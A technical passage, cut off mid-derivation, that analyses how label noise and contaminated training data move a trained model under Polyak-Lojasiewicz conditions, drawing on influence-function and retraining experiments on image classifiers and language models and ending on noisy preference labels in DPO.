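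Gradient flow on the noisy loss reaches the line $a+b=1$ in a time of order one, then moves slowly along it. The curvature along the line is about $\varepsilon/2$, so moving most of the way to the noisy loss's minimiser takes a time of order $2/\varepsilon$, which is two million here. Stopping early would therefore limit how far the noise moves the parameters in this example, but this protection does not depend on the PL constant of the clean loss.

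### Gradient descent with a persistent error

Training may stop before it reaches a stationary point, and the errors in the data may change during the run. To cover these cases, let every step of gradient descent use a wrong gradient:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,(\nabla F(\theta_k)+e_k),\qquad\|e_k\|\le\delta.$$

For $\eta\le1/L$, the upper bound that $L$-smoothness places on the loss gives

$$\begin{aligned}F(\theta_{k+1})&\le F(\theta_k)-\eta\langle\nabla F(\theta_k),\nabla F(\theta_k)+e_k\rangle+\frac\eta2\|\nabla F(\theta_k)+e_k\|^2\\&=F(\theta_k)-\frac\eta2\|\nabla F(\theta_k)\|^2+\frac\eta2\|e_k\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

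Expanding the square cancels every inner product of the gradient with the error, so the direction of $e_k$ does not matter. Applying PL to the middle term and writing $\delta_k$ for the gap $F(\theta_k)-F^*$ gives

$$\delta_{k+1}\le(1-\eta\mu)\,\delta_k+\frac{\eta\delta^2}2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta_k\le(1-\eta\mu)^k\,\delta_0+\frac{\delta^2}{2\mu}.$$

The effect of the starting point shrinks at the usual linear rate, leaving a floor of $\delta^2/(2\mu)$, the same value as for a stationary point. A smaller step size slows the approach without lowering the floor. With $L=\eta=1$, $\mu=0.01$, $\delta=0.1$ and an initial gap of 10, the bound after 1,000 steps is 0.5004, and further training can lower it by only about 0.0004.

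Control theorists study this kind of result as input-to-state stability. Sontag (2025), in *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization*, defines it through a function $\omega(\theta)$ that is zero at the minimisers and positive elsewhere. The system is input-to-state stable if

$$\omega(\theta(t))\le\max\{\beta(\omega(\theta(0)),t),\ \gamma(\delta)\},$$

where $\beta$ tends to zero as time passes and $\gamma$ tends to zero as the errors do. The PL bound has this form, with the loss gap as $\omega$ and a sum in place of the maximum.

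Sontag relates the shape of $\alpha$ in $\|\nabla F\|\ge\alpha(F-F^*)$ to the errors that gradient flow can withstand. If $\alpha$ increases without limit, as under PL, the flow is stable for errors of any size. If $\alpha$ increases but levels off, the errors must stay below a threshold. In the earlier logistic example $\log(1+e^k)+\log(1+e^{-2k})$, the slope to the right of the minimiser never exceeds 1, so a persistent push of 0.1 towards larger $k$ shifts the solution slightly, but a push of 1.1 drives $k$ to infinity. If $\alpha$ is positive but can fall back towards zero, the guarantee is weaker and depends on the errors accumulated over the run.

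Cui and colleagues use the same one-step inequality to prove corresponding results for gradient descent with finite steps. They do not need one smoothness constant for the whole space, because the step size may depend on the value of $L$ at the current loss level. For ordinary PL, their general theorem gives a neighbourhood with a loss gap of up to $2\delta^2/\mu$, four times the floor derived here. They also show that stability near the solution is not enough, using the loss $\log(1+x^2)$. Its slope is about $2/x$ for large $x$, so a constant error of 0.01 is larger than the slope beyond $x\approx200$. With that error, a run that starts at 100 still returns to the neighbourhood of zero, but one that starts at 250 can keep moving away indefinitely.

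These theorems also assume that the loss grows without limit in every direction, which makes the set of minimisers bounded. *Input-to-State Stability of a Bilevel Proximal Gradient Descent Algorithm* (2022) notes that Sontag's earlier result for descent towards a set of minimisers requires the gradient norm to grow in the same way. If the loss is also twice continuously differentiable and PL everywhere, Ben Nejma's theorem then implies that it has a unique minimiser, as a strongly convex loss does.

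Networks with unbounded valleys do not satisfy the growth condition. The floor on the loss still holds, because its derivation does not use that condition, but the weights need not converge. In the linear model above, a constant gradient error along the line $a+b=1$ makes gradient descent move along that line forever while the clean loss stays at zero.

Overparameterisation can also destroy the stability of the loss. *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow* (2023) studies linear regression in which a product of weights replaces a single coefficient, and finds that input-to-state stability no longer holds over the whole space. The paper instead gives conditions on the starting point and the size of the error. The two-weight network $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ shows why both are needed. Near the saddle at the origin, the gradient norm is almost equal to the distance from the saddle. If a run comes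 within 0.01 of the saddle, gradient errors no larger than 0.01 can cancel the gradient and hold the run there, at a loss of about $\tfrac12$. At the minimiser $(1,1)$, the PL ratio is 2, and the same error would raise the loss by only about 0.000025.

### Changing a single example

In learning theory, a training method is stable if changing one training example has little effect on the trained model. Stability is useful because it limits the difference between the training loss and the loss on new data. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, prove that PL implies a form of it. They assume that single-example gradients have length at most $B$, that the training loss satisfies PL with the same $\mu$ for every possible training set, and that training converges to a global minimiser. If one removes example $i$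 and retrains, the error on that example changes in expectation by at most

$$\frac{2B^2}{\mu(n-1)}$$

plus a term for incomplete convergence. If training stops with a loss gap of $\tau$, that term is of order $B\sqrt{\tau/\mu}$. For a million examples, $B=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, the main term is 0.0002.

The proof applies the perturbation bound twice. At the solution found without example $i$, the gradient of the full training loss is at most $B/n$, because only example $i$ contributes to it. PL then limits the excess full loss there to $B^2/(2\mu n^2)$. Similarly, the original solution almost minimises the reduced loss. The error on example $i$ equals $n$ times the full loss minus $n-1$ times the reduced loss, so it differs between the two solutions by at most order $B^2/(\mu n)$. This holds even when there are many minimisers, because the two training losses together determine the error on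 example $i$.

Charles and Papailiopoulos show that changing one training example changes the error on any input by at most $2B^2/(\mu n)$, but they need another assumption. The minimiser of the original loss nearest to the retrained solution must be the one that the original training found. This is always true when the minimiser is unique. They call the assumption "extremely strict" and say that it generally fails when there are infinitely many global minima, as there are in an overparameterised network.

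The factor $1/n$ also disappears if a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is wrong. If the minimiser is unique, it moves by at most $2\varepsilon B/\mu$, where $B$ is the most that an error can change per unit of distance. The error on any input therefore changes by at most $2\varepsilon B^2/\mu$, which does not depend on $n$. At 5% contamination, with $B=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, this bound is 10 nats (units of the natural-logarithm error).

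### Two wells

The function $(x^2-1)^2$ fails PL because it has two wells of equal depth, at $-1$ and 1, with a ridge between them at 0. Suppose that the clean loss is this function with a slight tilt,

$$F(x)=(x^2-1)^2-0.01x,$$

which makes the right-hand well deeper. Noise that adds $0.02x$ reverses the tilt, and the global minimiser jumps from about 1 to about $-1$. The gradient has changed by only 0.02 everywhere. The curvature at the bottom of each well is about 8, so a formula that used it as $\mu$ would predict a movement of at most 0.0025 and an excess loss of at most 0.000025. The actual movement is 2 and the actual excess loss is 0.02.

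That excess loss is still small, for a reason that has nothing to do with PL. If $|G-F|\le\rho$ at both the noisy and the clean global minimiser, then

$$F(\hat\theta)\le G(\hat\theta)+\rho\le G(\theta^*)+\rho\le F(\theta^*)+2\rho.$$

This inequality holds for any shape of loss. If the error on each example lies between 0 and $M$, contamination at rate $\varepsilon$ gives $\rho\le\varepsilon M$ and an excess clean loss of at most $2\varepsilon M$. However, training has to find the *global* minimiser of the noisy loss, whereas the PL bound covers every stationary point. The inequality also doesn't limit how far the minimiser can move, as the jump between the wells shows.

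Gradient descent is less sensitive than the global minimiser. The change of tilt moves the ridge only from about $-0.0025$ to 0.0025, so with small steps, only runs that start between these two points end in a different well. They make up 0.25% of the starting points between $-1$ and 1. Charles and Papailiopoulos construct a related example in which the model predicts $w^2x^2+wx$ from a single weight $w$. For every $n$, they find two datasets of $n$ examples that differ in only one example, and starting points near a ridge at $w\approx0.598$ from which gradient descent ends in a different well for each dataset. The error on one test example then differs by at least $\tfrac12$, however large $n$ is. Stochastic gradient descent with step size 1 usually ends in the same well for both datasets, because its first step almost always uses an example they share and moves both runs off the ridge in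 the same direction. The expected difference between the two runs is then of order $1/n$.

### Staying in the region where PL holds

Under local PL, the perturbation bound holds if the noisy run ends inside the region where PL holds. In the tilted double well, the curvature is at least 3.68 wherever $x\ge0.8$, so the bound there is $0.02/3.68$, or about 0.0054. The bottom of the right-hand well moves by 0.0025, which is within the bound. The new global minimiser at $-1$ lies outside the region, so the bound does not apply to it.

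Errors in the gradient can push a training run out of a good region. Sontag (2021), in *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, illustrates this with the loss $\tfrac12x^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1. If the error is larger than the slope and points the opposite way, a step of any length raises the loss, and a long enough step leaves the interval.

Suppose PL holds with constant $\mu$ throughout the connected region around the starting point where the gap is at most $c$. On the edge of that region, the gradient norm is at least $\sqrt{2\mu c}$. If the error bound $\delta$ is smaller than this, gradient flow with errors still lowers the loss at the edge, so it cannot leave the region. In the two-weight network, PL holds with $\mu=1$ where the loss is at most $\tfrac18$, so a flow that starts there stays there as long as its errors are below $\tfrac12$. Extending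 the argument to finite steps also requires a smoothness constant, which the loss does not have on this region.

The condition can also be checked after training. If PL holds in a ball of radius $R$ around the noisy solution $\hat\theta$ and $\delta<\mu R$, the criterion from Chatterjee's theorem is met, and gradient flow on the clean loss from $\hat\theta$ converges to a clean minimiser inside the ball. For $\delta=0.1$ and $\mu=0.01$, the radius must exceed 10. A PL ratio measured only at $\hat\theta$ bounds the excess loss if $F^*$ is known, but does not show that a clean minimiser is nearby.

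### Random and systematic errors

The worst-case bound depends only on the size of the errors, but random errors partly cancel when averaged. Suppose that each example adds an independent error to the gradient, with mean zero and expected squared length $s^2$. The average of $n$ such errors has expected squared length $s^2/n$. Substituting this for $\delta^2$ gives a bound of $s^2/(2\mu n)$ on the expected excess loss, which is 0.00005 for $s=1$, $\mu=0.01$ and a million examples. If the errors all have length 1 and point the same way, $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is 50, however many examples there are.

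This calculation fixes the weights before the noise arrives, but training chooses the weights to fit the noise. In least squares one can work out the effect exactly. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the targets raises the expected clean training loss by

$$\frac{\sigma^2r}{2n},$$

where $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the weights can move the $n$ outputs. With $r=1{,}000$ and a million examples, the increase is $0.0005\,\sigma^2$. A model that can interpolate has $r=n$, so the increase is $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ for any amount of data. Errors average out only if the model is unable to fit them one by one.

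Label errors can have a nonzero mean even when they are chosen at random. Suppose that the right answer to a question is always "yes", but 5% of the labels, picked at random, are "no". Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95. The model's most likely answer is still correct, but its loss on clean data is 0.051 nats, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. If the same number of wrong labels instead covers one topic that makes up 5% of the data, the model learns the wrong answer for that whole topic. The contamination rate $\varepsilon$ is 5% in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from $\varepsilon$ alone. Corrected losses for flipped preference labels are designed for the random case.

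Noise that changes from step to step has even less effect. For stochastic gradient descent, the noise floor was $\eta L\sigma^2/(2\mu)$, which shrinks with the step size. With $L=1$, $\mu=0.01$, $\eta=0.001$ and a typical error of $\sigma=0.1$, the floor is 0.0005. A persistent error of the same size gives a floor of 0.5, which is a thousand times higher.

### From average loss to behaviour

Even a tight bound on the excess loss limits only the average, so the loss can still be much higher on a few tokens. For example, the excess is 0.01 nats per token if the model is unchanged on 99.9% of tokens and 10 nats worse on the remaining 0.1%. An increase of 10 nats divides the probability of the right token by about 22,000, which would reduce a probability of 0.9 to 0.00004. If responses are 500 tokens long and each has at most one such failure, half of them could contain one. More failures are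 possible if the model improves slightly on other tokens, since those gains offset the losses in the average.

The bound has to be much smaller to exclude rarer failures. A 10-nat failure on one token in a million adds 0.00001 to the average loss. With $\mu=0.01$, $\delta^2/(2\mu)$ is below that only if $\delta$ is below 0.00045. With $B=1$, the bound $\delta\le2\varepsilon B$ guarantees this for contamination rates up to about 0.02%. Inputs that never occur in the clean data add nothing to the clean loss, so no bound on that loss limits what the model does with them. The input $(1,0)$ in the linear model never occurred in the clean data, and one wrong example in a million determined the prediction for it.

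The distance bound can cover every input, but only at a lower contamination rate. If an output's log-probability changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance in the weights, it differs by at most $B\delta/\mu$ between the clean and noisy solutions. Keeping this difference to at most 0.1 nats with $B=1$ and $\mu=0.01$ requires $\delta\le0.001$, which corresponds to a contamination rate of 0.05%. $B$ must also hold for new inputs, and the clean solution must be the one that clean training would have found.

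The table lists each claim with the premises that it needs.

| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| The clean gradient at the noisy solution is at most $\delta$ | The noisy solution is a stationary point, and the gradient error there is at most $\delta$ |
| The gradient error is at most $2\varepsilon B$ | A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples is wrong, and no single-example gradient at the noisy solution exceeds $B$ |
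| The excess clean training loss is at most $\delta^2/(2\mu)$ | The clean gradient is at most $\delta$, and the clean loss satisfies PL at the noisy solution |
| Some clean minimiser lies within $\delta/\mu$ | The clean gradient is at most $\delta$, and PL holds globally or in a ball of radius greater than $\delta/\mu$ around the noisy solution |
| The solution itself moves by at most $\delta/\mu$ | The clean gradient is at most $\delta$, and the clean loss is strongly convex, or PL with a unique minimiser |
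| Gradient descent with persistent errors approaches a gap of at most $\delta^2/(2\mu)$ | PL and $L$-smoothness wherever the run goes, and a step size of at most $1/L$ |
| Removing one example changes the error on it by at most $2B^2/(\mu(n-1))$ in expectation | Global PL with the same $\mu$ for every training set, single-example gradients of at most $B$, and convergence to a global minimiser |
| Changing one example changes the error on any input by at most $2B^2/(\mu n)$ | The premises for removing one example, and the original solution is the original minimiser nearest to the retrained solution (always true if the minimiser is unique) |
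| The effect of the errors shrinks as the dataset grows | Independent gradient errors with mean zero, and a model that cannot fit them individually |
| No output's log-probability changes by more than $B\delta/\mu$ | The solution itself moves by at most $\delta/\mu$, and the log-probability changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance for every input considered |

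## Whether retrained networks move as the bounds predict

One can test a perturbation bound by training a network twice, changing only some of the data the second time, and comparing the results. Two networks can be close in their weights, average loss or outputs on particular inputs, and closeness in one does not guarantee closeness in another. Training is also random, because the starting weights and the order of the examples usually differ between runs. The test therefore needs a control pair of runs on identical data to measure how far apart randomness alone drives the networks.

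### The influence function

Retraining once for every example is too expensive for most networks, so researchers estimate the effect of a single example from derivatives at the trained weights. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the training loss $F$, and give example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, which here is not a contamination rate. The loss becomes $F(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$, and its gradient vanishes at the new minimiser $\theta_\varepsilon$:

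$$\nabla F(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

Now expand both gradients around $\hat\theta$, where $\nabla F$ is zero, and drop terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. With $H$ for the Hessian of $F$ at $\hat\theta$, this leaves $H(\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\approx0$, so

$$\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

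The influence function is the derivative $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and by the chain rule this changes the error on a test example by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla\ell(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

When several examples are altered, their estimated shifts add. The total predicted shift is $-H^{-1}d$, where $d$ is the noisy gradient minus the clean gradient at $\hat\theta$. If every eigenvalue of $H$ is at least $\mu$, this shift has length at most $\|d\|/\mu$, which is the distance bound $\delta/\mu$. The influence estimate is sharper because it uses the direction of $d$ as well as its length.

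The derivation assumes that training has converged, the minimiser is isolated, and the Hessian is invertible. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out, over-parameterised networks have many optima, and training usually stops at weights that are neither optimal nor stationary. The Hessian there is singular or has negative eigenvalues. The standard fix is damping, which adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to the Hessian, or to an approximation of it without negative eigenvalues, before inverting.

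Even when all three premises hold, the formula can fail to predict the effect of removing an example. In the earlier linear model, the single wrong example has zero error and zero gradient at the unique minimiser $(5,-4)$, so its estimated influence is zero. This estimate is correct as long as the example keeps some positive weight. Removing the example makes every point on the line $a+b=1$ a minimiser. Gradient descent that continues from $(5,-4)$ stays there, but a new run from $(0,0)$ ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

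### Tests on image classifiers

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared the influence estimate with actual retraining on MNIST handwritten digits. They began with logistic regression, adding a penalty on large weights that makes the loss strongly convex. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

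Koh and Liang then trained a convolutional network with 2,616 weights on a tenth of the data. After 500,000 steps it had not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping of 0.01. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. The test was made easier by removing only the 100 most influential images and by continuing from the trained weights after each removal instead of starting again.

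Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, also started retraining from the trained weights, but tested many more networks. On the small Iris dataset they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay and 0.51 for one trained without it, whose Hessian was singular. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

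Correlations were lower in larger networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.95 in the small convolutional network to 0.24 in ResNet-50. Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for VGG13 was 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without. In the small MNIST network, correlations also dropped when Basu and colleagues removed images of modest influence instead of the most influential ones.

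On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes without removing any training images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. By comparison, the bound $2B^2/(\mu n)$ on the effect of changing one example is about 0.00017 for the illustrative values $B=1$ and $\mu=0.01$.

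Incomplete convergence also weakens the perturbation bound. If the gradient of the noisy loss still has norm $r$ when training stops, the clean gradient can have norm as large as $\delta+r$, and the distance bound becomes $(\delta+r)/\mu$. Basu and colleagues measured a gradient norm of about 20 at their trained ImageNet weights. If that figure describes the full training loss, a single image's gradient would need a norm of 24 million to contribute as much.

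### What the estimate does track

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the discrepancy between the estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because the estimate describes a change near the trained weights, whereas retraining starts from the initial weights.
- The proximity gap arises because damping penalises movement away from the trained weights.
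- The non-convergence gap is the effect of training for longer, which would have changed an unconverged network anyway.
- The linearisation error comes from the first-order approximation.
- The solver error comes from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

For logistic regression, all five terms were zero to three decimal places. For a two-layer transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, the first three were 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7, measured as average distances between the networks' outputs. The other two, the linearisation and solver errors, were 5.0 and 3.3.

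Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that leaves out the three large gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Starting from the trained weights $\theta_s$, it gives the weights that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_i(\theta,\theta_s)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on example $i$ has moved from its trained value. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. At $\varepsilon=0$ the minimiser is $\theta_s$ by construction, whether or not training had converged. The PBRF describes how the model changes to fit $z$ better or worse while staying close to its current predictions and weights.

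The table gives Pearson correlations on MNIST between the influence estimate and the change in test loss after each procedure.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

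Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. With 20 points, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.23 in magnitude, so most of the differences among the retraining results mean little. A randomly chosen example also usually has a small effect, which noise can easily hide. The small sample and the random selection help explain why these correlations are so much lower than Koh and Liang's 0.86.

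The influence estimate contains some information about real retraining. In another test, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference, which cancels the effect of the extra training. Across four datasets, the correlation between this difference and the influence estimate ranged from 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single continued run.

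The close match with the PBRF, however, is not evidence about the PL constant. Damping adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of a positive semidefinite matrix, so the estimated movement after a removal is at most $\|\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)\|/(n\lambda)$. This limit resembles the bound $\delta/\mu$, but the experimenter chooses $\lambda$, which was 0.001 in most of these tests, and the limit would be the same even if the training loss had a completely flat valley.

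Contamination usually affects many examples at once, which makes the linear approximation even less reliable. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, note that removing a group can move the optimum far enough to make the first-order estimate inaccurate. As Bae and colleagues removed more of the data in their experiments, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew.

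### Retraining language models

Recent work on language models mostly accepts that influence estimates do not predict retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) aims to approximate the PBRF instead. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) interprets a score as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF.

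Direct retraining tests now tend to remove large parts of the data. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes the usual measure, the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, one retrains the model on many random subsets, predicts the loss for each subset by adding up influence estimates, and correlates the predictions with the measured losses. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 with 100 subsets, each containing half of the WikiText-2 training text, and uses rank correlation. Such a score is useful for finding influential data, but it cannot confirm a bound on the size of a perturbation, because the rank correlation would be the same if every prediction were a thousand times too small.

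Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a more targeted design. They removed sentences containing a chosen grammatical construction or fact, then trained GPT-2-type models on the full and filtered text, with budgets from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. To check that the removed sentences had taught the construction or fact, they tested whether only the model trained on the full text preferred correct sentences to incorrect variants. They then tested whether influence estimates picked out the removed sentences.

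On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact in question. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which Ruis and colleagues found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

The paired models started from the same weights but were trained on data in independently drawn orders, so differences between them reflect both filtering and order. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the effect of leaving out a single example is highly sensitive to this kind of randomness. Measuring how far a data change moves the weights would require knowing how far the order alone moves them.

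### When runs separate

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of data order and other training noise. They trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random distortions of the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its ends. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, which Frankle and colleagues took to mean below 2 percentage points.

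When the copies separated at initialisation, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for MNIST. The barrier in test error disappeared when they separated later, after 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and after 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Giving the copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-20 a full-length training run after the split made no difference, so the barrier did not disappear merely because they had less time to move apart.

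In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the training noise altogether. They trained two copies of a network on identical batches in the same order, and slightly changed one copy's weights at a chosen step. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the final networks, but the same change later in training was not.

This experiment is also relevant to altered data, because altering an example initially causes a small change in the weights. With plain gradient steps of size $\eta$ and batches of $B$ examples, replacing one example shifts the weights by $\eta/B$ times the difference between the two gradients. If the altered example appears early, that shift could be enough to lead training to a different solution.

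In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the effect of a small change to the weights depends on when it is made. Gradient flow from $(0.5,-0.499)$ ends close to $(1,1)$, and from $(0.499,-0.5)$ it ends close to $(-1,-1)$. These starting points are only 0.0014 apart, but their solutions are 2.83 apart because the points lie on opposite sides of the line along which the flow converges to the saddle. Once the flow has reached $(0.5,0.5)$, adding 0.001 to one weight moves the final solution by only about 0.00035.

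Near a saddle, a quadratic approximation predicts that the distance between two runs grows exponentially. Kwok and colleagues did not see either the distance or the barrier grow exponentially over training, so the approximation does not describe the whole divergence. They found that wider or shallower networks and longer step-size warm-up reduced the sensitivity near initialisation but did not eliminate it.

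Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. This makes a local perturbation bound more plausible for fine-tuning than for pretraining, since the original and altered runs are more likely to stay in the same region. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and in some cases more pretraining made a language model less stable. Kwok and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Juneja and colleagues that training noise can lead fine-tuned language models to solutions separated by a barrier.

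A barrier between two solutions rules out a single convex region containing both, but PL can still hold. In the two-weight network, PL holds around a curved valley floor even though barriers separate minimisers on it. Earlier studies had joined independently trained vision networks by curved paths of constant loss, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths to exist between all the networks they examined.

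### Weights, average loss and individual outputs

The evidence that retrained networks stay close is strongest for average loss. Kwok and colleagues trained copies of a network until the copies had similar training and test performance, although many had barriers between them. The average can also stay the same when the training data changes. Frankle and colleagues cite an experiment by Nagarajan and Kolter in which small networks started from the same weights and trained on disjoint subsets of MNIST. Test error stayed constant along the straight line between the trained networks' weights.

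Two copies of a network can end with weights far apart even without a barrier between them. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between copies that separated at the point of stability was more than half the distance a network travels during training. It was about half for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier height were strongly correlated in some settings but not in general.

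Two networks can have no barrier between them and still give different answers. In Frankle and colleagues' full networks, the two copies disagreed on about the same number of images no matter when they separated, although the number fell gradually at the latest separation points for some ResNet-20 variants. Only sparse networks, from which the researchers had deleted most of the weights, showed a clear link between the absence of a barrier and agreement. Copies of sparse ResNet-20 networks that separated at initialisation disagreed on about 1,100 test images, half the maximum possible given their error rates. Those that separated after the networks became stable disagreed on about 350, or 21% of their maximum.

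Individual predictions can be fragile even when training is convex. Koh and Liang froze all but the top layer of a pretrained image network and trained that layer to distinguish dogs from fish using 1,800 images, which is logistic regression on fixed features. The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. They then attacked each of the 591 separately. For 57% of them, an imperceptible change to one training image (0.06% of the training set) made the retrained classifier get that test image wrong. Changing two training images raised the figure to 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one of the 591. Koh and Liang observe that the attack moves the training example in a direction of low variance, where the other data do little to constrain the classifier. The loss is flat in such directions, so a gradient error moves the solution furthest there.

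Distance between weights may be the wrong measure, because swapping or rescaling hidden units moves the weights without changing any output. These changes can also put a barrier between two networks that compute the same function, so Kwok and colleagues also measured barriers after lining up the two networks' hidden units with a matching algorithm.

The objection applies to comparing the endpoints of two runs, but not to the PL bound, which limits the distance to the *nearest* clean minimiser, where any rearranged copy of a minimiser also counts. A suitable test would start from the noisy solution, train on the clean data until the loss reached its minimum, and measure how far the weights moved. The nearest clean minimiser is at most that far from the noisy solution, and the distance moved could be compared with $\delta/\mu$ if $\mu$ were known.

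However, the stable sparse networks from the two runs disagree on 350 images. The runs therefore learned different functions, which symmetry cannot explain.

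## What guarantees for noisy training data assume

The distance bound $\delta/\mu$ needs a PL constant, and no one has established one for a trained language model. Some theorems about noisy training data avoid this problem by assuming more about the model or the noise. Many recent ones concern human preference data, where wrong labels are common. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular preference dataset, are noisy.

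### Preference data and DPO

A preference example consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that annotators prefer response $a$ to response $b$ with probability $\sigma(r_a-r_b)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. If $r_a$ exceeds $r_b$ by 2.2, they choose $a$ about 90% of the time.

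Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Write $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability that the model gives response $a$ to the prompt, and $\pi_0(a)$ for the same probability before preference training. For a preferred response $a_w$ and a rejected response $a_l$, the margin is

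$$z=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w)}{\pi_0(a_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l)}{\pi_0(a_l)}\right),$$

and the DPO loss is $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. At the start $z=0$ and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, then with $\beta=0.1$ the margin is 0.139 and the loss is 0.626.

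The DPO loss is binary cross-entropy, so it has no finite minimiser on a single example. Its minimiser may also differ from the intended policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the optimal RLHF policy does not minimise the DPO loss when a certain condition on the data fails. In that case, a bound on the distance to the DPO minimiser for clean data gives little information about the distance to the intended policy.

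### What flipped labels change

Suppose that annotators would prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $p$, and that each label is then flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon$. The dataset shows $a$ as preferred with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, this probability is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the better response is still preferred more often. But the noise moves the probabilities towards one half. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.56.

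The change is not a uniform rescaling of the rewards. Suppose response $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, each with probability 0.9. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds add, so $a$ beats $c$ with probability 0.988. Flipping each preference label with probability 0.2 changes the log-odds for these three comparisons to 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. The first two no longer add up to the third, so no assignment of rewards reproduces the noisy probabilities under Bradley-Terry.

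### Robust DPO

If the flip rate is known, one can correct the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over the random flips equals the clean loss:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-z)=\ell(z).$$

Writing the same equation for $-z$ gives two linear equations in $\hat\ell(z)$ and $\hat\ell(-z)$, with the solution

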